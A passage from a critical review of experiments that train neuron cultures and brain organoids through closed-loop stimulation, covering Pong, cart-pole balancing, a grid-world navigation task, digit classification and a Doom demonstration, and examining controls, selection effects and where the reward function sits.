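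Reversing the contingency means giving the random pulses after hits and the regular burst after misses. Both remaining explanations predict that the cultures would then get worse at Pong, so this test can't distinguish between them. It would show whether the improvement depends on which feedback follows a hit or a miss. If the score still rose, the improvement would have to come from stimulation in general or from a decoder that suits the medium.

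Yoked replay, which gives one culture the feedback produced by another culture's play, tests the same thing without changing the pulses. For the gel, the researchers could play a recorded game into a fresh sample and compare the position of its paddle with that of the recorded ball. If stored stimulation explains the gel's improvement, the score should improve as usual, even though the paddle no longer affects the game.

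Researchers have run controls similar to this last one on other tasks. Masumori and colleagues stopped the stimulation at random times, and Bakkum, Chao and Potter replayed training stimuli in their 2008 experiment. For Pong, Kagan and colleagues left such tests to future work. They also proposed lengthening the delay between the cells' activity and its effect on the game, which was about five milliseconds in their system. If strengthening depends on a short-lived trace of recent activity, the improvement should disappear once the delay is longer than the trace lasts.

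## Organoids trained to balance a pole

Robbins and colleagues trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole, in work they posted as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Cell Reports* in 2026. They used software to identify, by trial and error, which of a range of stimulation patterns helped. For the Pong cultures, by contrast, Kagan and colleagues decided in advance which pulses would follow a hit and which would follow a miss.

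### Software that chooses the stimulation

The method grew out of Steve Potter's research at Caltech and Georgia Tech. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) recounts that cultures had already steered robots and simulated animals, but either without a defined goal or by fixed rules that involved no learning. In that study, Potter's group trained simulated networks to move an artificial animal into a target area and keep it there. According to Yaron and colleagues, the training needed a spike-timing rule, stimuli that produced clearly different responses, and random background stimulation. The background pulses kept the network stable. Potter's group had found in both simulated and living networks that such pulses stop spontaneous bursts from disrupting patterns created by tetanic stimulation.

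Bakkum, Chao and Potter applied the method to living cortical cultures in 2008. Their software selected patterned stimuli according to how well each had worked, which steered a culture towards the researchers' target activity. Robbins and colleagues draw on the earlier team's observation that different patterns succeed at different times. If the effect of a burst depends on the network's state at the time, a fixed feedback signal will help at some moments and do harm at others, whereas software that keeps re-evaluating its patterns can adjust.

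### Choosing the neurons

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, much as a person moves a hand to balance a ruler on the palm. A pole left alone always falls, whereas a paddle that never moves in Pong still hits some balls. Each episode starts with the pole slightly off balance and ends when the pole leans more than 16 degrees.

Before an organoid starts the task, the researchers record its spontaneous activity and pick up to 32 sites with frequent, strong spikes. They then stimulate each site 50 times, twice a second, and measure how the other sites respond. One measure is the share of pulses that produce a spike at another site within 10 milliseconds, which suggests a direct connection. Another is the average number of spikes there between 10 and 200 milliseconds after a pulse, which reflects signals that travel through several neurons.

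The researchers use these measurements to choose two input neurons and two output neurons, preferably with strong direct connections between them. They avoid inputs that often set off network-wide bursts, because a burst would activate both outputs at once. They also choose a separate group of training neurons, without regard to their connections. If no episode in the first 15 minutes lasts longer than 10 seconds, they try different inputs and outputs.

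This search can find a circuit that balances the pole well without any learning. If the input neuron that signals a lean to the right happens to excite the output neuron that pushes the cart to the right, the cart will move under the falling pole from the start. Across 30 experiments, the strength of the direct connections accounted for about 45% of the variation in each experiment's best performance. A high score may therefore reflect a well-chosen circuit, so the evidence for learning has to come from comparing different kinds of training.

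### From pole angle to force

The software signals the angle of the pole, θ, through the rate at which it stimulates the two input neurons. The rates that Robbins and colleagues report fit the formula

*f* = [7 × (0.15 ± sin θ)]²,

with a plus sign for one neuron and a minus sign for the other. When the pole is vertical, both neurons receive about 1.1 pulses per second. At 8 degrees, one receives 4.1 and the other almost none. At 16 degrees, the rates are 8.9 and 0.8.

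Every 200 or 300 milliseconds, the software counts the spikes of the two output neurons and pushes the cart towards the more active neuron's side. The force depends on the difference between their smoothed spike counts, up to 10 newtons. The smoothing gives the latest count a weight of 80%, so one extra spike from either neuron produces a push of 8 newtons.

When the pole is nearly vertical, most of these short windows contain no input pulse, so the organoid receives very little information about small tilts, and its spontaneous spikes can easily push the cart the wrong way. The input also leaves out how fast the pole is falling, which a good controller would use. These limits help explain why even a successful organoid repeatedly drops the pole.

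### When the training pulses arrive

The organoid receives no training pulses while it is balancing the pole. At the end of each episode, the software compares the average length of the last five episodes with that of the last twenty. If the five-episode average is lower, such as 9 seconds against 12, the software may stimulate the training neurons. Otherwise, it sends no pulses. The longer average prevents one unlucky episode from triggering pulses.

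Robbins and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Null:** the organoid receives no training pulses.
- **Random:** after a drop in performance, the software stimulates five randomly chosen training neurons in quick succession.
- **Adaptive:** after a drop in performance, the software stimulates two training neurons, favouring choices that have preceded long episodes.

In the random and adaptive conditions, the software repeats the pattern ten times a second for 300 milliseconds. The random condition imitates earlier training methods, including the random pulses after a miss in Pong. Each period of play, called a training cycle, lasts about 15 minutes and is followed by 45 minutes of rest.

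### How the software assigns credit

In the adaptive condition, the software keeps a value *V* for each pair of training neurons. (The written formula refers to single electrodes, but the results track pairs, and the arithmetic is the same.) At the end of each episode it updates every value:

*V* ← *V* + 0.3 × (*R* − *V*) × *E*.

*R* is the length of the episode. *E* is an eligibility trace, which records how recently the software used the pair. It rises by 1 when the software selects the pair and otherwise shrinks to 30% of its previous size with each episode. This trace is a number in the computer's memory, unlike the eligibility trace discussed for Pong, which was a possible temporary mark on the connections between neurons.

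Suppose there are three pairs, A, B and C, each with a value of 10, the lowest the software allows.

| Episode | Pair stimulated beforehand | Length | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | None | 22 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | B | 12 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

The first episode's length exceeds A's value by 20, and A's trace is 1, so A's value rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6. The organoid gets no pulses before the second episode, but A's trace is still 0.3, so A gets some of the credit for that episode too. By the third episode, A's trace has shrunk to 0.09, so the poor result barely affects A's value.

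The chance of selecting a pair is its value divided by the sum of all the values. After the third episode, A has a 44% chance, B 29% and C 27%. The software therefore keeps trying the other pairs, which is useful if the best pair changes over time.

The formula gives a pair credit for long episodes, whether or not its pulses caused them. Pulses follow a bad run, when performance tends to recover anyway, so every pair will get some undue credit. This adds noise to the values but doesn't favour one pair over another. It also can't explain a difference between the three conditions, since organoids in all of them have bad runs and recover.

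### The reward is in the computer

The update adds an eligibility trace to the basic reinforcement-learning rule. The software is the learner, its action is the choice of a pair, and its reward is the length of the episode. The organoid is part of the software's environment, so the software has to discover how it responds to each action.

The organoid never receives the number *R*. The training signal indicates only whether recent average performance has fallen, so a drop from 30 seconds to 5 can trigger exactly the same pulses as a drop from 13 to 12. The software searches for pulses that make the cells' own plasticity rule change the connections in a useful direction. Whether the organoid and the software together should count as a system with a reward function is a separate question.

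Robbins described the software to UC Santa Cruz as an "artificial coach" that tells the organoid to "tweak it a little bit in this way". The software guides the changes and the organoid makes them, as with a coach and a pupil, but the organoid only has to change when stimulated, without understanding the instruction or wanting to improve.

### Results of the three conditions

Robbins and colleagues judged each cycle by its 90th-percentile episode length, which only the longest tenth of its episodes exceeded. They called a cycle proficient if this length was more than 20.5 seconds, a level that the best of their random controllers reached only 1% of the time. The preprint covers 38 experiments on 16 organoids and more than 125 hours of recordings. The numbers of proficient cycles below are calculated from the percentages it reports.

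| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The publicity for the published paper gives a success rate about twice the preprint's because it reports a different training schedule (last row), not an improvement made after 2024. UC Santa Cruz gives rates of 4.5% for random training and 46% for "consistent adaptive training", while the preprint gives 22.8% for adaptive training. But the preprint already included the higher result, for experiments in which every cycle was adaptive. ScienceAlert also attributes the 46% to continuous adaptive feedback. The data that Robbins and colleagues released with the paper cover 432 training cycles, exactly the total in the preprint, although they come from 19 organoids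 rather than 16.

The 46% figure is the share of cycles in which the best tenth of episodes lasted longer than about 20 seconds, not the share of attempts in which the organoids kept the pole up, as "winning rate" might suggest. In one experiment that Robbins and colleagues present as representative, the balancing time rose from a baseline of 10 seconds to over 60 in several adaptive cycles, well past the threshold.

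### What the comparison can establish

The fairest comparison is between 22.8% and 4.4%, because those cycles came from experiments that alternated between conditions, so slow changes in an organoid's health or excitability would affect both. Comparing 46% with 4.5% mixes the effect of choosing the pulses with the effect of using one method throughout. Nobody reported experiments that used random training in every cycle, which would separate the two effects.

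Even the fairer comparison is flawed, because random training stimulated five neurons at a time (15 pulses per burst) and adaptive training stimulated two (6 pulses per burst). A short pattern on two neurons may work better than a longer one on five, no matter which two the software picks.

The selection rule makes this a serious possibility. Ten training neurons form 45 pairs. If one pair had a value of 60 and all the others stayed at 10, the software would choose that pair only 12% of the time. The preference would be stronger if the software scored single neurons, but either way, much of the adaptive training uses pairs with no special record of success. A condition with randomly chosen pairs would show how much the software's choices add.

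Robbins and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of neuron pair matters. They added up the changes in performance after each use of a pair, and some pairs had totals beyond what a random walk would produce. These pairs often shared a neuron. With dozens of pairs, though, a few will look effective by chance. A stronger test would be to train again using only the pairs that had done best, and compare the results with training that used only the pairs that had done worst.

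Random training did slightly better than no training (p = 0.031), which the researchers take as a sign that organoids can learn something even from generic pulses. I put little weight on this, since both conditions produced three proficient cycles. All the significance tests also treat cycles as independent, although many came from the same organoid and good cycles tended to cluster over several hours. The advantage of adaptive over random training (p = 0.001) is more convincing, but its exact p-value relies on the same assumption of independence.

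The recordings also show that the organoids' responses to the pole changed. In one proficient organoid that the researchers examined closely, the force on the cart had no clear relation to the pole's angle early in a cycle. By the last third of the cycle, the outputs pushed the cart one way when the pole leaned left and the other way when it leaned right, around a balance point slightly off vertical. Greater activity alone would not have produced this pattern.

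### Forgetting during the rest

The organoids' gains "do not persist after the 45-min rest period" between cycles, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks*. The Pong cultures also seemed to start again in each session, but the organoid experiment narrows the time it takes for the gains to disappear to less than an hour. Robbins calls the result short-term learning.

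The organoid starts each cycle from the same baseline, but the software's record of which pairs work appears to carry over. Robbins and colleagues plot the software's values over an entire experiment of several cycles. This carryover could help explain why continuous adaptive training did better than alternating training. The software needs several cycles to compare 45 pairs, because an episode of 10 seconds allows at most 90 tries in a cycle and only some of them follow a burst. It collects that information sooner when every cycle is adaptive. Part of the improvement from one cycle to the next could therefore come from learning by the software rather than the organoid.

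The researchers suggest that good cycles cluster because an organoid passes through states lasting several hours in which it is easier to train. They prefer this to the explanation that the clusters come from values the software keeps between cycles. Erasing those values before every cycle could distinguish the two explanations, because the clusters should then remain only if they come from the state of the tissue.

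It is also unclear why the organoids forget. David Haussler, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Cruz that lasting improvement will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. Work by Potter's group suggests first trying something simpler, random background pulses, which preserved patterns created by tetanic stimulation. The pulses might also preserve the effects of training if spontaneous bursts during the rest disrupt them.

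### Blocking the synapses

For the published paper, the team added an experiment with two drugs. AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) names them as NBQX, which blocks AMPA receptors, and APV, which blocks NMDA receptors. Both receptors respond to glutamate, the main chemical neurons use to excite one another. AMPA receptors carry most of the fast signals, while many lasting changes in synapses depend on NMDA receptors. The organoids no longer improved when both receptors were blocked. Performance recovered after the researchers washed the drugs out, according to Santa Cruz Works' *UC Santa Cruz Trains a Mini “Brain” to Play Cartpole*.

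The loss of the improvement under the drugs is good evidence against an electrical artefact. If stimulation pulses had been leaking into the recording, they would have kept leaking with the drugs present, and the improvement would have remained. An effect like that of the gel that played Pong also seems unlikely here, because the gel had no synapses for drugs to block.

The test is weaker evidence that training changed the synapses. Blocking AMPA receptors cuts most of the communication between the input neurons and the output neurons, so the organoid can hardly control the cart. It would fail to improve even if improvement normally came from something other than synaptic change, such as a temporary rise in the excitability of certain cells. APV alone, which Isomura's group used, would be more informative because it leaves most fast signals intact.

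### Plasticity in human organoids

Whether organoids can retain a change for longer depends partly on whether their synapses have the necessary machinery. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025), in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, looked for this machinery in organoids grown from human stem cells for up to 14 weeks. Several of the researchers work at Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment.

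The organoids expressed genes for the components of AMPA and NMDA receptors, and the activity of most of these genes levelled off between weeks 8 and 12. They also switched on immediate early genes, which respond within minutes to a neuron's activity and help start the production of proteins that stabilise a memory. Coordinated waves of activity first appeared in week 4. By week 8 the waves were slower, larger and longer, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a more densely connected network.

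At week 14, the team applied theta-burst stimulation, short, rapid bursts that experimenters often use to change synapses in brain slices. Some responses grew stronger and others weaker, over both short and long periods, and the changes depended on which input the researchers had stimulated. This dependence on input matters for training because a change that affected every connection equally could make an organoid more or less active, but could not teach it to push the cart left for one signal and right for another.

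These organoids had no task and received no feedback, so the experiment shows plasticity, not goal-directed learning. The result still makes it less likely that organoids forget because their synapses are incapable of lasting change. The comparison is loose because Robbins and colleagues used mouse tissue, which they guided to develop into cortex and placed on the chip at 25 days old, while Alam El Din and colleagues used older human tissue with cells typical of several brain regions.

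The human organoids also contained some dopamine-producing neurons, which the mouse cortical organoids were not grown to include. In an animal, such neurons can supply the factor *r* that scales plasticity according to success. In the organoids, nothing yet makes these neurons fire when a task goes well, so they do not provide a reward signal. An experimenter could try stimulating them after long episodes. The measure of success, which now stays in the computer, would then reach the cells as a chemical signal.

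## Navigation, digit recognition and Doom on a commercial culture platform

Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, sells a device called the CL1, which holds up to about 800,000 human neurons on a chip with 64 electrodes. The device keeps the neurons alive for up to six months, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. Researchers without a laboratory can run their own code on these devices over the internet.

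In 2026 several groups used the CL1 for tasks other than Pong. In these experiments, software selected or trained more of the system than in earlier ones, so it is harder to tell what the cells contributed.

### Following a smell to food

In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had 26 cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The agent could step forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor indicated whether the food's smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind.

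The software converted this reading into a single pulse rate and sent it to all the input electrodes at once. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses per second, "left" became 4, "ahead" became 22 and "right or behind" became 40. The software then counted spikes in three other regions of the chip, one for each action, and compared each count with that region's spontaneous activity. The region with the highest relative count determined the move. In the final layout, the input electrodes were equally far from all three regions, so the cells had to respond to different pulse rates with activity in different regions.

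After each move, the software calculated a reward: 2 for reaching the food, −0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise the change in the strength of the smell. If the reward was positive, the culture received five 80-millisecond bursts at 100 pulses per second. If it was zero or negative, the culture received pulses at irregular intervals, and each electrode had a one-in-three chance of being used. Both kinds of feedback lasted twice as long as the move.

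This rule seems to treat correct turns as mistakes. The strength of the smell depends on the distance to the food, which does not change when the agent turns on the spot. A correct turn would therefore earn zero reward and trigger random pulses, and only a step forward could trigger the structured bursts.

### Searching 1,296 settings

Zhou and colleagues tested 1,296 combinations of six stimulation and game settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the current, the width of each pulse, and two that controlled the pace of the game. They first tested the combinations on 16 cultures in episodes of 30 moves. They then tested the best 64 on ten new cultures, either in one episode of 150 moves or in five episodes of 30 moves with two-minute rests. They kept 12 combinations that consistently beat the baselines. The search took more than 4,000 hours of play.

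All 12 used the strongest current in the range, so better settings may lie outside it. The first stage had favoured a faster game, but all 12 used the slower of the two remaining step lengths, which suggests that the ranking was not entirely stable.

With the best settings, the cultures earned 1.18 times as much reward in the single long episode, and 1.25 times as much over the five short ones, as a deep Q-network given the same number of moves. A deep Q-network is a reinforcement-learning program that uses an artificial neural network to estimate the value *Q* of each action. The cultures earned 3.6 and 5.6 times as much, respectively, as a baseline in which recordings of spontaneous activity moved the agent.

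The researchers also measured how often the agent took the correct action for the sensor reading. An agent choosing at random would do so 33% of the time.

| Five-episode game | Agreement in episode 1 | Agreement in episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Best 1%, wrong decoders | 32% | 29% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Medium without cells | 7% | 9% |

### Two controls with limited force

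The chips without cells show that the electronics could not solve the task alone. But their agreement was far below chance, so they were a poor stand-in for a culture that fires at random. With few spikes to count, the decoder probably kept repeating one action and left the agent facing a wall.

For the "wrong decoders", Zhou and colleagues replayed the best recordings but matched the three regions to the wrong actions. Agreement fell to around chance, and they conclude that performance depended on the correct mapping. But the drop follows from arithmetic. Three actions can be matched to three regions in six ways. Whichever region is most active, exactly two of the six give it the correct action, so agreement averaged over all six is always one third. If the true mapping scores 53%, the other five must average (200 − 53)/5, or 29%. Recordings of random activity would pass the same test if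 someone had selected them for high scores under the true mapping.

Agreement still rose from 33% to 41% with one of the wrong decoders, which swapped left and right but kept "forward". Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the learning to better-timed forward steps. This would be expected if only forward steps could lead to the structured bursts.

The experiment had no control group of living cultures that received the smell signal without the feedback, or with feedback from another culture's game, so it cannot show that the feedback caused the improvement.

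### How much comes from picking the winners

If none of the 256 trials in the second stage involved any learning, and their scores varied by chance along a bell curve, the best 1% would still average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 10% would average 1.8. Choosing settings by score optimises reward without changing anything in the cells, and it guarantees that the chosen results look good.

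A rise from one episode to the next is harder to explain by selection, because independent luck would lift all five episodes equally. But cultures also drift, and drift builds up. If a culture's responses happen to drift towards the correct mapping, its agreement rises and its total score puts it among the best. Drift away from the mapping has the opposite effect. The best 10% gained 1.6 percentage points per episode and the worst 10% lost 1.0. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as real adaptation that was not aligned with the task. That may be right, but random drift would produce the same pattern. Their significance tests compare the groups after selection, so they do not correct for selection.

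Zhou and colleagues answer that each setting's score was an average over several cultures, whose separate drifts should partly cancel out, and that the chosen settings also produced learning in different cultures at other times. This is the right kind of evidence, but they give no separate scores for the test on other cultures. The second stage used new cultures but involved another round of selection, and the published figures come from the winners. Fixing the 12 settings in advance and reporting every result from a fresh set of cultures would show how much of the advantage remains.

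Two other features of the design complicate the result. The food appeared in the same sequence of places in every episode, so a test with new places would be useful. The rest between trials was two minutes, the same as between episodes. If learning survives the rest between episodes, some of it should carry over into the next trial. But agreement in the first episode was near chance even in the best group. A change of settings between trials might explain this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out carry-over.

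### Telling zeros from ones

Zhou and colleagues used a fixed, untrained decoder. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder first and then tried to improve the culture with feedback. They used a single culture on a CL1 to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each image shrunk to 16 pixels and delivered through 16 electrodes.

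In the open-loop phase, the researchers recorded the culture's responses to known digits, trained the decoder on them, and then froze the decoder. In the closed-loop phase, the culture received feedback after each answer, in sessions of 1,000 digits lasting about three hours.

| | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.5 microamps | 2.5 microamps |
| Pulse width | 160 microseconds | 160 microseconds |
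| Pulse rate | 100 per second | 5 per second |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |

Schottlender and colleagues based these signals on the free-energy principle and describe the second as unpredictable. But they specify only a low pulse rate and no randomness in timing or location, and a steady train of five pulses per second is easy to predict. Both signals use the same current, which removes one of the differences between the two signals in Pong.

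The researchers compared several ways of encoding pixel brightness. Depending on the encoding, brighter pixels produced faster pulses, tighter bursts, earlier pulses, or pulses at a different phase of a repeating cycle. The decoder used either the first spike to arrive or the number of spikes in successive time bins. The table gives the best session for each combination of encoding and decoding.

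| Encoding | Decoding | Sessions | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | First spike | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Pulse rate | Spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Pulse rate | First spike | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Phase | Spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Pulse timing | First spike | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

The trained decoder already scored 91.9% before any feedback, so at most 3.7 percentage points of the 95.6% could come from the culture's learning. Zeros and ones are also easy to separate, since a one fills the middle of the picture and a zero leaves it empty. The culture only had to preserve that difference in its responses.

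Accuracy fell in the other four combinations, in two of them almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The feedback, or drift over three hours, may have changed the culture's responses so that they no longer matched what the decoder had learned. The burst encoding had far more sessions than the others, so it had more chances to produce an exceptional one. Its top score came from four sessions with carefully chosen electrodes. In 39 sessions with electrodes whose activity drifted, the best result fell from 88.0% to 83.3%.

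Schottlender and colleagues report no sessions with sham feedback, so it is unclear whether feedback helped even in the best case. Accuracy dropped to 50.6% with four digits, where guessing would give 25%.

### How the Doom demonstration worked

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game set in a maze of corridors. Their character moved clumsily and died often. No scientific article describes the demonstration, but the independent researcher Sean Cole published the code and notes as *doom-neuron*.

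In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, the company's chief technology officer says that a demon on the left of the screen causes stimulation on the left of the cells' sensory area. In Cole's code, however, a program learns what stimulation to send rather than following a rule fixed in advance.

DOOM Neuron, a documentation site built from the code, lists three trained networks, all running on an ordinary computer:

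- The **encoder** receives the picture, the distances to walls and the positions of enemies. It chooses a pulse rate and a current for each of eight electrodes.
- The **decoder** multiplies eight spike counts by trained weights to score 54 possible combinations of moving, turning and shooting. One of the counts comes from the stimulated electrodes themselves.
- The **value network** predicts future reward and helps to train the other two.

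Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains them on rewards for kills, survival and similar events. Training normally requires calculating how a small change in one part of a network affects the result, which is impossible when part of the network is living cells. Cole's program therefore treats the stimulation as an action. It tries different pulses and makes those that precede high rewards more likely.

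The cells received separate feedback, each kind through its own three electrodes. DOOM Neuron's *Feedback system* gives these default values:

| Event | Pulses | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward above 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Reward below −1 | 90 | 60 |
| Killing an enemy | 40 | 20 |
| Taking damage | 50 | 90 |

For the last two events, the software increased the stimulation when the outcome differed from the value network's prediction. An expected kill might trigger 44 pulses at 22 per second, and an unexpected one 100 pulses at 50 per second. This difference between outcome and prediction is named "surprise" in the code, but it measures an error in predicting reward, not how improbable the pulses were.

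Kagan told Scientific American that wrong moves led to random signals and right moves to structured ones. The settings include an "unpredictable" option for damage, with pulses at 5 per second for four seconds, but the device code in the documentation never uses it and sends a regular train of pulses. The default rates also reverse those in Pong, where success brought the fast burst. If fast bursts strengthen the activity that precedes them, the Doom feedback would strengthen activity that led to damage.

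### Separating the cells' learning from the software's

In his notes, Cole rejects the suggestion that the software did all the learning. His main evidence is two controls that replace the spike counts with zeros or random numbers, and he reports that both "result in zero learning".

With zeros, that outcome is inevitable. The decoder has no constant term, so its scores are

scores = *W* × *s*,

where *W* holds the weights and *s* the spike counts. If *s* is zero, every action has a score of zero and the program picks among all 54 at random, whatever the weights are. With random numbers, nothing the encoder does can reach the decoder. Both controls cut the only path from the game to the action. They show that the decoder needed a signal from the encoder, but a cable that passed the signal along unchanged would give the same result.

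Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, showed the problem by running the code without neurons. In 451 episodes on one type of processor, 27% passed a threshold for good performance with the signal intact, compared with 7% when random numbers replaced it and 8% when zeros did. The agent never killed anything, but it survived longer with the signal intact. Since the difference appears without any cells, it cannot be evidence that cells learn. Buntz likewise concludes that only the same controls on a living culture could settle the question.

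*The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026), an earlier article, emphasised Cole's remark that the decoder tends to become a "policy head", meaning that it learns to play the game itself. That remark applies to an optional, more complex decoder. The video used the simple linear one, so the decoder is less likely to have been playing alone. The encoder remains the main candidate for learning the game in place of the neurons, because it has the whole game state and can learn which pulses produce which actions.

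Cole also reports that reward kept improving after he froze the encoder. This is better evidence, but he gives no figures and does not say whether he also froze the decoder, which continues to learn by default. A convincing test would freeze both, then compare cultures that receive feedback from their own game with cultures that receive feedback replayed from another game.

The hybrid system can also be compared with the same algorithm controlling the game directly. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone but gives no figures. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* reports no sign of such a test and suggests that the algorithm would probably play better without the cells, which it compares to an unreliable game controller. Even if the hybrid clearly played better, that would not prove that the cells learned, because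 a fixed network that transforms signals usefully might also help. Replacing the culture with a simulated network that cannot change would test for this.

### Learning from fewer examples

Cortical Labs advertises that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". The main evidence about training data comes from Khajehnejad and colleagues, who compared the Pong cultures with three deep reinforcement-learning programs (a deep Q-network, PPO and A2C). They trained 150 copies of each program for 70 rallies per copy, about as many as a culture played in one session.

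Unlike the cultures, the programs showed no significant gain in rally length, and by the end their rallies were shorter. The human cultures had the largest percentage improvement, partly because they started unusually poorly. Changing the programs' learning rates or the number of examples per update made little difference, although the researchers acknowledge they could not test every setting.

Matching the number of rallies is reasonable, but the information in each rally did not match. Khajehnejad and colleagues tried three input formats:

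1. The change in a picture of 40 by 40 pixels between two frames.
2. The change in four numbers, which gave the ball's position and the top and bottom of the paddle.
3. The ball's height, in eight steps, and its distance from the paddle's side of the court.

The researchers designed the third format to resemble the cultures' input, but as they describe it, it omits the paddle's position. The cultures' electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle, so a culture could play well by moving up whenever the "above" electrodes were active. A program given only the ball's height on the court cannot determine whether to move up or down. The second format has a similar gap, because how far the ball and paddle have just moved does not show which is higher. The picture contains more of the necessary information, but a program has to learn to interpret it within 70 rallies. Giving the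 programs the ball's position relative to the paddle would be a fairer test.

The choice of algorithm for comparison also matters, because deep reinforcement learning is known to need many examples. In the grid world, the sensor has three readings and the agent has three actions, so a simple program could keep one estimate of *Q* for each of the nine combinations. In 150 moves it could try each combination about 17 times. Zhou and colleagues excluded such programs because, they argued, these do not capture the complex learning of neural networks. But a claim that living neurons learn from unusually few examples should be tested against the simplest program that can do the task. The active-inference program that matched the human cultures at Pong already shows that learning this fast does not require living tissue.

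In the grid world, the deep Q-network needed at least four times as many episodes to match the score that the cultures reached after five. This comparison excludes the 4,000 hours of play used to find good settings for the cultures and the roughly 9,500 settings the researchers tried for the network.

With more practice, the programs outperform the cultures. The three Pong programs overtook the cultures after tens of thousands of rallies with the picture input, and the deep Q-network eventually reached about 75% of the maximum possible reward in the grid world. Zhou and colleagues note that their cultures were still improving after five episodes, but nobody has shown how far they would get. The Pong cultures did not improve from day to day.

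## Where the reward function is in these experiments

Every experiment with a task had a success criterion, but the experiments differed in how the software used the result. In the simplest set-ups, the software only switched stimulation on or off. In others, it also calculated a numerical reward, which a program used to adjust part of the system.

| Experiment | Success criterion (set by the researchers) | Feedback to the cells | Numerical reward anywhere? | What software optimised on the score |
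|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, 2001 | A spike at a chosen site soon after a pulse | Stimulation stops | No | Nothing |
| Mixed signals | None | None | No | Nothing |
| Robot near a wall | Turning away | Stimulation stops | No | Nothing |
| Target activity, 2008 | Matching the target | Patterned pulses | Yes, a record of how well each pattern worked | Choice of pattern |
| Pong cultures | Hitting the ball | Regular burst or random pulses | Only in a pilot study | Layout of the motor regions |
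| Pong gel | Hitting the ball | None | No | Nothing |
| Pole-balancing organoids | Balancing for longer | Bursts after performance drops | Yes, the length of each episode | Choice of neurons to stimulate |
| Grid world | Reaching food | Regular bursts or random pulses | Yes | Stimulation and game settings |
| Zeros and ones | Correct answer | Fast burst or slow pulses | No, only right or wrong | Decoder, trained on labelled digits |
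| *Doom* | Kills, survival and similar events | Pulses that vary with the event | Yes | Encoder, decoder and value network |

Half of these cases involve a numerical reward, but nobody has shown that the number entered the cells' plasticity rule. Most of the information in the reward never reaches the cells. In the grid world, reaching the food earned a reward of 2, and a step that made the smell slightly stronger earned much less. Zhou and colleagues sent the same five bursts after both. The organoids' training signal was just as coarse. *Doom* comes closest to a graded reward, because the number of pulses after some events grew with the error in the predicted reward.

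Zhou and colleagues describe their system with an equation that separates the designer's part from the culture's. In simplified form it is

θ<sub>next</sub> = *g*(*r*(score), θ),

where θ is everything in the culture that shapes its responses, *r* is the rule that turns the score into feedback, and *g* is how the culture changes as a result. The designer writes the score and *r*, but *g* belongs to the cells.

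The Pong experiment had a numerical reward only in its second pilot study, where a program chose between layouts of the motor regions. Kagan and colleagues scored each rally as min(hits, 10)/10 − 1, which runs from −1 for no hits to 0 for ten or more. The program favoured layouts that returned more balls, so the score worked as a reward, although they call it a loss.

### How a preference can do the work of a reward

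Active inference has no separate reward. It uses a prior preference, *p*(*o*), which is a probability distribution over future observations. A system compares its possible plans, π, by their expected free energy and picks the plan with the lowest value:

*G*(π) = −E[ln *p*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*q*(*s* | *o*, π) ‖ *q*(*s* | π))].

The preference term, −E[ln *p*(*o*)], is low when the plan leads to observations the system prefers. In the information term, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new observations would shift the system's beliefs about hidden states *s*. A plan therefore does well if it brings preferred observations or if it resolves uncertainty.

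Suppose a programmer gives the regular burst after a hit a preference of 0.9 and the random pulses after a miss a preference of 0.1. The logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, a difference of 2.20. A plan that hits 60% of balls scores 0.44 higher than one that hits 40% (0.2 × 2.20). The advantage would be the same if each hit earned a reward of 2.20 and each miss earned nothing.

The conversion works for any reward *r*(*o*) over a finite set of observations. Setting *p*(*o*) = e<sup>*r*(*o*)</sup>/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives ln *p*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) − ln *Z*. The constant ln *Z* is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. Friston (2023) means this when he says in *The sentient organoid?* that the theory generalises reinforcement learning by absorbing preferred states into prior preferences.

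The information term is what separates the two approaches. It equals *H*(*o*) − *H*(*o* | *s*), where *H*(*o*) is the entropy of the observations a plan leads to and *H*(*o* | *s*) is the part that remains even when the hidden state is known. If the state fully determines the observation, that remainder is zero and

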